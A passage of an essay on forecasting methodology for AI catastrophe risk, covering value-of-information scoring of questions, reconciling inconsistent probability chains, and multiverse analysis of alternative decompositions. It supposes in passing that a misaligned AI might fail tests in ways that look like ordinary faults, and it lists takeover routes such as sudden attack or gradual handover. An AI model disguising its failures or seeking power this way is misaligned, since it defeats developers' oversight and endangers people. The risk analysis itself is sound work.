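The value of a question is the average divergence over its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing this by the value of learning whether extinction will happen gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that answering the question would remove.

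One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the loss of basic freedoms to AI systems by 2030 a 0.5% chance, and said that such a loss would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. By the law of total probability, the chance of extinction without it would be about 0.05%. The divergence between the updated and original extinction forecasts is 0.367 if the loss happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.00198. Learning whether extinction will happen would give an average divergence of 0.00791. Learning the answer to the 2030 question would therefore remove an average of 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction, even though the answer would probably be "no".

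The researchers reduced the 75 questions to a shortlist, partly by asking superforecasters for one-minute judgments. The eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered some of them. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that several questions would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
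| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods and services a year by themselves, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high, and alignment is very hard and politically neglected, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
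| No AGI exists that tests and experts judge to be aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The researchers also gave the superforecasters ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. Questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored 0.00%. They are easy to resolve and have plenty of data, so they do well on the two rules that are easiest to apply.

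The interviews therefore seem a good way to find informative questions, but the study is too small to show which questions are best. No difference between the averages for individual questions was statistically significant, and the one person at 25% accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.55%. The survey also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of worry, because all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

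As in the institute's adversarial collaboration, the two groups would choose different components. Learning whether anyone builds an aligned AGI by 2070 would remove about 40 times as much of the experts' uncertainty as of the superforecasters'. Value of information depends on what a person already believes, so this rule can show which components matter to each forecaster but can't supply one cut for both groups. It can also make a prior view harder to change, because someone who gives an event almost no chance will find it uninformative, leave it out and never have to defend that estimate.

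Without a time limit, the rule favours components that nearly restate the outcome. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, and assuming that catastrophe can happen only through his chain, learning whether APS systems will become feasible by 2070 would remove about 11% of his uncertainty. Learning whether events will get as far as a high-impact failure would remove 56%. Learning whether they will reach the disempowerment of humanity would remove 95%, but that answer would come too late to be a warning.

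The Forecasting Research Institute asked for events at several dates partly for this reason. Questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.5% and 1.2%. In August 2024, the institute opened ten of its questions to the public on Metaculus, and the earliest of those due in 2030 will show whether people change their forecasts by as much as they expected.

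### The cost of acting on the wrong cut

In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) scores each candidate decomposition by how well it accounts for the evidence. Decision-makers may commit to one only if its score passes a threshold, which is higher the more serious a mistake would be. Until one passes, the analyst keeps the rival decompositions open and records which evidence would decide between them.

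In Pareschi's cybersecurity example, an attacker may deliberately lead analysts to the wrong decomposition, and analysts who commit to a decomposition early make this easier. A misaligned AI system might similarly fail tests in ways that look like ordinary faults, so that its developers treat the failures as a product problem. Pareschi's method assumes the list of possible factors already contains the right ones, so it would not protect forecasters against a route they hadn't imagined.

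Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that does 20 units of harm. With the earlier stage forecast of 1.4%, the safeguard is worth 0.28, so buying it wastes 0.72. With the displacement forecast of 30%, it is worth 6, so failing to buy it loses 5. This gives a government that can't decide between the forecasts a good reason to buy the safeguard, but no reason to believe that 30% is correct. If the forecaster chose the displacement cut because underestimating the risk would be so harmful, and the government then also allowed for that harm, it would be counted twice.

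### How the rules sort the cuts

The table shows how the rules apply to the cuts by stage, actor and barrier. It leaves out cost because cost affects when to commit to a cut, not which components belong in it.

| Rule | By stage | By actor | By barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | Good for products and adoption | Poor for "wrong goals" | Good for incidents, poor for "in time" |
| Usable data | Three of four steps | Human actors only | Hazard and containment |
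| Each step depends only on the one before | Weak, because AI products now speed up invention | Weak, because AI systems do some of the developers' work | Weak if barriers share a monitor |
| Complete list | Misses a takeover from inside a developer before wide adoption | Misses harm from many systems that each have acceptable goals | Misses a handover in which no barrier fails |
| Value of information | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster |

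The cut by stage does best on clear questions and on data, largely because both rules are easier to satisfy when AI resembles familiar technology. But it omits the route that most worries people who expect a sudden takeover. A sceptic can defend the cut by putting data first, while a worried forecaster can reject it by putting completeness first. Both rules are respectable, so the choice of which matters most can be a hidden degree of freedom too.

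In any cut, a forecaster should define the outcome clearly and include a residual branch. Without a clear outcome, totals from different cuts can't be compared, and without a residual branch, the total is too low whenever an omitted route is possible. Rules about data, independence and value of information, by contrast, involve trade-offs that people with different evidence or purposes can reasonably make differently.

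The rules are therefore more useful for correcting a cut than for choosing one. A forecaster who adopts the cut by stage could add a route for takeover before wide adoption and replace "important work" with something a clairvoyant could check. If a component has no data, the forecaster can keep it and give a wide range. A forecaster who removes it can at least state the probability this implies, 0% for a route or 100% for a step, so that readers can substitute their own.

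## What can a forecaster do with several cuts at once?

A forecaster who has applied these rules may still have several cuts that look defensible. Suppose one person estimates the risk of AI catastrophe this century in three ways, several weeks apart.

| Cut | Estimates | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to catastrophe | Somebody builds a powerful system (50%), it is misaligned (40%), and people fail to stop it (25%) | 5% |
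| Speed of progress | AI improves suddenly (20% likely, with a 40% risk) or gradually (80% likely, with a 5% risk) | 12% |
| Steps to survival | Nobody builds such a system (50%), or somebody does but methods for aligning it are ready in time (80%) and every developer uses them (50%) | 30% |

A coherent person would get the same total from every cut, so some of these estimates have to change. The forecaster can average the totals, find the source of the contradiction and fix it, publish all three, or build a model that gives each a weight.

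### Averaging the totals

The arithmetic mean of 5%, 12% and 30% is 15.7%. Lifland combined Samotsvety's answers using the geometric mean of the odds. For these three forecasts, the odds are 1 to 19, 3 to 22 and 3 to 7, and the cube root of their product is about 0.145, which corresponds to a probability of 12.7%.

The right average depends on why the forecaster thinks the cuts disagree. If exactly one of the three cuts is sound, and each is equally likely to be that one, the law of total probability gives the arithmetic mean. If all three are rough estimates of the same opinion, with errors of similar size in log odds, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense.

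The spread of the totals is more informative than either average. Cuts that gave 15%, 16% and 16% would have the same arithmetic mean of 15.7%, but the forecaster would have much less to explain. The spread can also matter for decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that does 8 units of harm, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 12.5%. Both averages are above that threshold, though 12.7% only just. Two of the three cuts give totals below it, which a reader who saw only an average wouldn't know.

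The spread also gives the forecaster a reason to look for the contradiction between the chains. In both, the chance that somebody builds the system is 50%. If somebody does, the risk is 10% in the catastrophe chain and 60% in the survival chain. One reason is that the catastrophe chain covers a single system, while the survival chain covers every developer, so the chance of a misaligned system is 40% in the first and 60% in the second. The other reason is that the survival chain treats any misaligned system as fatal, while the catastrophe chain includes a 75% chance that people stop it.

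Once the forecaster allows for every developer and for the chance of stopping a misaligned system, the two chains become the same calculation. The risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × the chance that people fail to stop the system. It is 7.5% if that chance is 25%, and 30% if it is 100%. The forecaster can focus on estimating that chance instead of averaging three totals.

### Reconciling inconsistent estimates

A forecaster who finds a contradiction between estimates still has to decide which one to change. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory helps people detect inconsistencies but gives no guidance on how to remove them. He observed that people give up opinions they are unsure of to keep ones they are sure of, but he couldn't define "sure" precisely. Lindley and colleagues tried to do so by asking people for a range around each probability and giving more weight to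 estimates with narrower ranges.

In their example of an energy crisis, an analyst directly estimates a 70% chance of a crisis. The analyst also estimates a 50% chance of a breakthrough in solar energy, and puts the chance of a crisis at 50% with the breakthrough and 80% without it. The last three estimates together imply a 65% chance of a crisis. If the 50% for the breakthrough is exact and the other estimates have unrelated errors of similar size, the best compromise is (70 + 2 × 65) / 3, or about 67%. The 65% gets twice the weight of the direct estimate because it averages two judgments whose errors partly cancel.

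On those assumptions, the compromise is three times as precise as the direct estimate, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. But someone who is too gloomy about the economy will probably be too gloomy in all three judgments about a crisis. When Lindley and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the compromise was still 67%, but it was only 1.5 times as precise as the direct estimate.

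A serious objection to averaging one person's cuts is that they share errors. Averaging three totals would reduce the typical error by 42% if their errors were unrelated, but by only 7% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster can still learn from the disagreement between their own cuts, but should not be much more confident in the average than in a single total. Involving other people helps more, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, note that the average of several people's estimates is generally better than the individual estimates.

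Reconciliation can also give a chain too much weight. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, a person puts the chance of dying of cancer at 35%, but the chance of getting cancer at 40% and of then dying of it at 70%, which multiply to 28%. The reconciled estimate is 31%, closer to the chain's total, because multiplying an estimate by a number below 1 shrinks its error. The extra weight is justified if the errors are random. If forecasters tend to understate every step, the chain's total will be too low, and giving it more weight makes the reconciled estimate worse.

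Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it very hard to supply the information their method needs. They also consider simply asking people to resolve their own inconsistencies, as the forecaster did with the two chains. They think the formal method is still useful because it draws attention to the information needed to resolve an inconsistency.

### The nearest coherent set

A simpler method finds the coherent probabilities closest to the ones a person gave. Suppose a forecaster gives 6% to takeover by sudden attack, 8% to takeover by gradual handover and 11% to takeover by either route, and treats the routes as mutually exclusive. The two routes add up to 14%, 3 points more than the 11% given for both together. The closest coherent probabilities are 5%, 7% and 12%, each one point away from the original figure.

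Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, explain that this correction is guaranteed to improve accuracy when the constraints involve only addition and subtraction. In the takeover example, the correction lowers the sum of the three estimates' squared errors by 0.0003, whether the takeover happens by attack, by handover or not at all. This gain is tiny, and it applies to the three estimates together. If no takeover happens, the sum falls from 0.0221 to 0.0218, but the forecast of takeover by either route gets slightly worse, rising from 11% to 12%. The guarantee doesn't cover chains, because forecasters multiply the steps.

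*Coherence weighting* combines several people's forecasts by giving more weight to people whose answers need less correction. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) corrected and weighted forecasts this way in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, and reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from 58 of the participants, all psychology students, who had judged related statements on 60 topics. For example, the participants gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers corrected everyone's answers before comparing weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

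Coherence helped to identify people who knew the answer, and it worked better when the researchers spread the related statements out than when they put them together. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the Moon will answer consistently without remembering any earlier answers. Someone who is guessing is more likely to be consistent if the statements appear together and the logic is obvious. Coherence was still an imperfect guide, because a student who was certain that Aldrin was first would also answer coherently despite being wrong.

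A forecaster who recuts an argument in a single document, as Carlsmith did in his appendix, is like a student who sees the related statements together. Agreement between the cuts would be stronger evidence if the forecaster made them weeks apart. But it is harder to identify experts on AI risk by their coherence, because no forecaster knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe the way some students knew who was first on the moon. Coherence on one topic is also a poor guide to accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students' answers on each topic by their coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved slightly if the related statements had been far apart and hardly at all if they had been together.

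### Reporting every defensible cut

Scientists can show how much a result depends on their choices without deciding which choice is best. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run the same analysis on every version of the data that reasonable choices could produce.

Steegen et al. applied it to two studies of whether fertility affects the religious and political views of single women and women in relationships differently. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, how to classify relationships and whom to exclude. Reasonable alternatives produced 120 versions of the data from the first study. The original researchers had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity, but the effect was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions. In the second study, it was significant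 in 88 of 210 versions.

Many of the differences came from different ways of classifying women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". A clearer question would have removed that ambiguity and reduced the 120 versions to 40. A multiverse analysis can therefore show researchers where they need better evidence.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) uses a similar method to examine a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It plots the results of different analyses in order of size and shows underneath which choices produced each one. The paper identifies 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates range from one fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Only 37 of them supported the original finding. The journal had published four critiques of how the original researchers analysed the data, but the curve made it unnecessary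 to settle those disputes, because even if readers accepted the researchers' most contested choices, changing almost any arbitrary choice made the effect statistically insignificant.

The forecaster in the example can present the three cuts similarly. Both chains now depend on the chance that a misaligned system appears and the chance that people fail to stop it. The table uses an assumed 50% chance that somebody builds a powerful system.

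| Chance that a misaligned system appears, if somebody builds one | People fail to stop it: 25% | People fail to stop it: 40% | People fail to stop it: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 12% | 30% |

The table contains all three original totals. The speed-of-progress cut includes neither factor, but its 12% is what a forecaster would get from 60% and 40%. Raising the chance of a misaligned system from 40% to 60% increases the risk by half, while raising the chance that people fail to stop it from 25% to 100% quadruples the risk. If the forecaster has time to research only one factor, it should be the chance that people fail to stop the system.

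Using several cuts is harder for forecasters than for scientists. A computer can run 1,728 analyses of the same data, but a person has to think afresh about each cut and will remember earlier answers. Three or four very different cuts are therefore probably more useful than dozens of similar ones. Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether their results as a whole could have arisen by chance, by shuffling the names among the hurricanes and repeating every analysis. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no data to shuffle, so they can show how much their answers vary but can't run this test.

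### When a bad cut gets a vote

Steegen et al. suggest averaging as a reasonable first step when all the choices seem plausible, although they don't reduce a multiverse to a single result. The condition matters because a bad cut can change an average a lot. Suppose somebody adds a fourth cut to the example, dividing catastrophe into 12 steps with a 50% chance each, for a total of 0.02%. The arithmetic mean of the totals falls from 15.7% to 11.8%, and the geometric mean of the odds falls from 12.7% to 2.9%.

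Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, discuss a similar problem for scientists, who have to decide when alternative analyses are arbitrary and when one is better justified than another. Forecasters can exclude the 12-step cut because someone who gives every step 50% is ignoring what the earlier steps imply about the later ones. Finding 0.02% too low is not a good reason to exclude it, because they would then be choosing cuts to fit their earlier opinion. A forecaster could apply the rules about clear questions, omitted routes and shared causes to each cut before calculating its total, and list the rejected cuts with the reasons.

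### Weighing rival structures in one model

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built with the modelling software Analytica. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and choose how much weight to give each person's estimates. They can also enter a risk estimate based on *outside-view* arguments, which compare AI with past cases instead of tracing the steps to catastrophe. For example, users might consider how often new species displaced older ones, or how often predictions of catastrophe came true.

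Users then choose how much weight to give the six premises and the outside view. If the premises together gave 12% and the outside view gave 2%, the weighted average would be 9.5% with weights of three to one in favor of the premises, and 7% with equal weights. The weights are no easier to justify than the components, but readers can see them and change them.

Users of the model can also specify how uncertain they are about the probability of each premise. When its builders increased this uncertainty around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. As in Bates's survey, the drop comes from using the median as the summary, and the median risk would rise instead if survival were the outcome that required every premise to hold. The builders recommend using the mean.

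The builders also think forecasters should be uncertain whether survival requires several things to all go right, as Soares argued, or could come about in many ways, because this depends on how a takeover might happen. They suggest comparing a model of each kind, but their own includes only Carlsmith's, in which several things must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Users can therefore weigh Carlsmith's model against the outside view, but not against a detailed model of the other kind.

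Participants in a workshop on the model agreed that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism, but didn't think switching to a chain for survival was the solution. They also found his intermediate step of a trillion dollars of damage awkward for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

Forecasters can include this uncertainty by making the structure itself a component. Suppose the forecaster in the example settles on a 60% chance that a misaligned system appears if somebody builds a powerful one. The forecaster also gives a 25% chance to the view that nobody could stop such a system, and 75% to the view that people would fail to stop it a quarter of the time. The risk is 30% on the first view and 7.5% on the second, so the total is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 7.5%, or about 13%. This happens to be close to the geometric mean of the original totals. The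 25% is a claim about AI, unlike the equal weights in an average, so critics can dispute it and evidence can change it.

### Who chooses the set of cuts?

A forecaster who uses several cuts is still free to choose which ones to include. Publishing only the steps to catastrophe and the speed-of-progress cut would give an arithmetic mean of 8.5%, while publishing only the speed-of-progress cut and the steps to survival would give 21%, and in either case the forecaster could honestly claim to have tried more than one cut.

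*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns of the same problem in multiverse analysis, where researchers can still add or omit analyses selectively, and proposes asking other people to supply analyses. This resembles the many-analyst studies, except that the outsiders contribute choices of analysis instead of separate results. Forecasters of AI risk could ask both sceptics and worried experts to nominate cuts, and then estimate all of them.

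A forecaster can also fix the cuts in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to a whole set of analyses, instead of just one, before seeing the results. Steegen et al. point out that committing to a single analysis stops researchers from choosing after they know the answer, but leaves the choice just as arbitrary. This protection is weaker for forecasters. Researchers usually can't predict exactly what their data will show, but someone who has thought about AI risk for years may guess the total from the list of components, before estimating any of them.

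Forecasters can avoid this difficulty by letting an opponent choose the cut. A sceptic and a worried forecaster could each propose a cut, and then each estimate the risk using both. The table gives invented results.

| Forecaster | Using the sceptic's cut | Using the worried forecaster's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% |
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 35% |

Changing the cut changes the sceptic's estimate by a factor of three and the worried forecaster's by a factor of less than two. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 20 with one cut and about 12 with the other, so most of their disagreement is about AI. If the sceptic had given 1% with one cut and 20% with the other, and the worried forecaster 2% and 35%, most of the variation in the four estimates would have come from the cuts.

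An opponent who chooses the components can skew the total, for example by proposing 20 steps to push it down or 20 routes to push it up. The two sides could agree beforehand on the exact outcome, a maximum number of components and a residual branch. They could also let the estimator object to an unclear component or add a missing one, as long as the estimator explains why before a total is calculated. If someone finds a fault after that, they can publish the corrected total beside the original to show how much the forecast changed.
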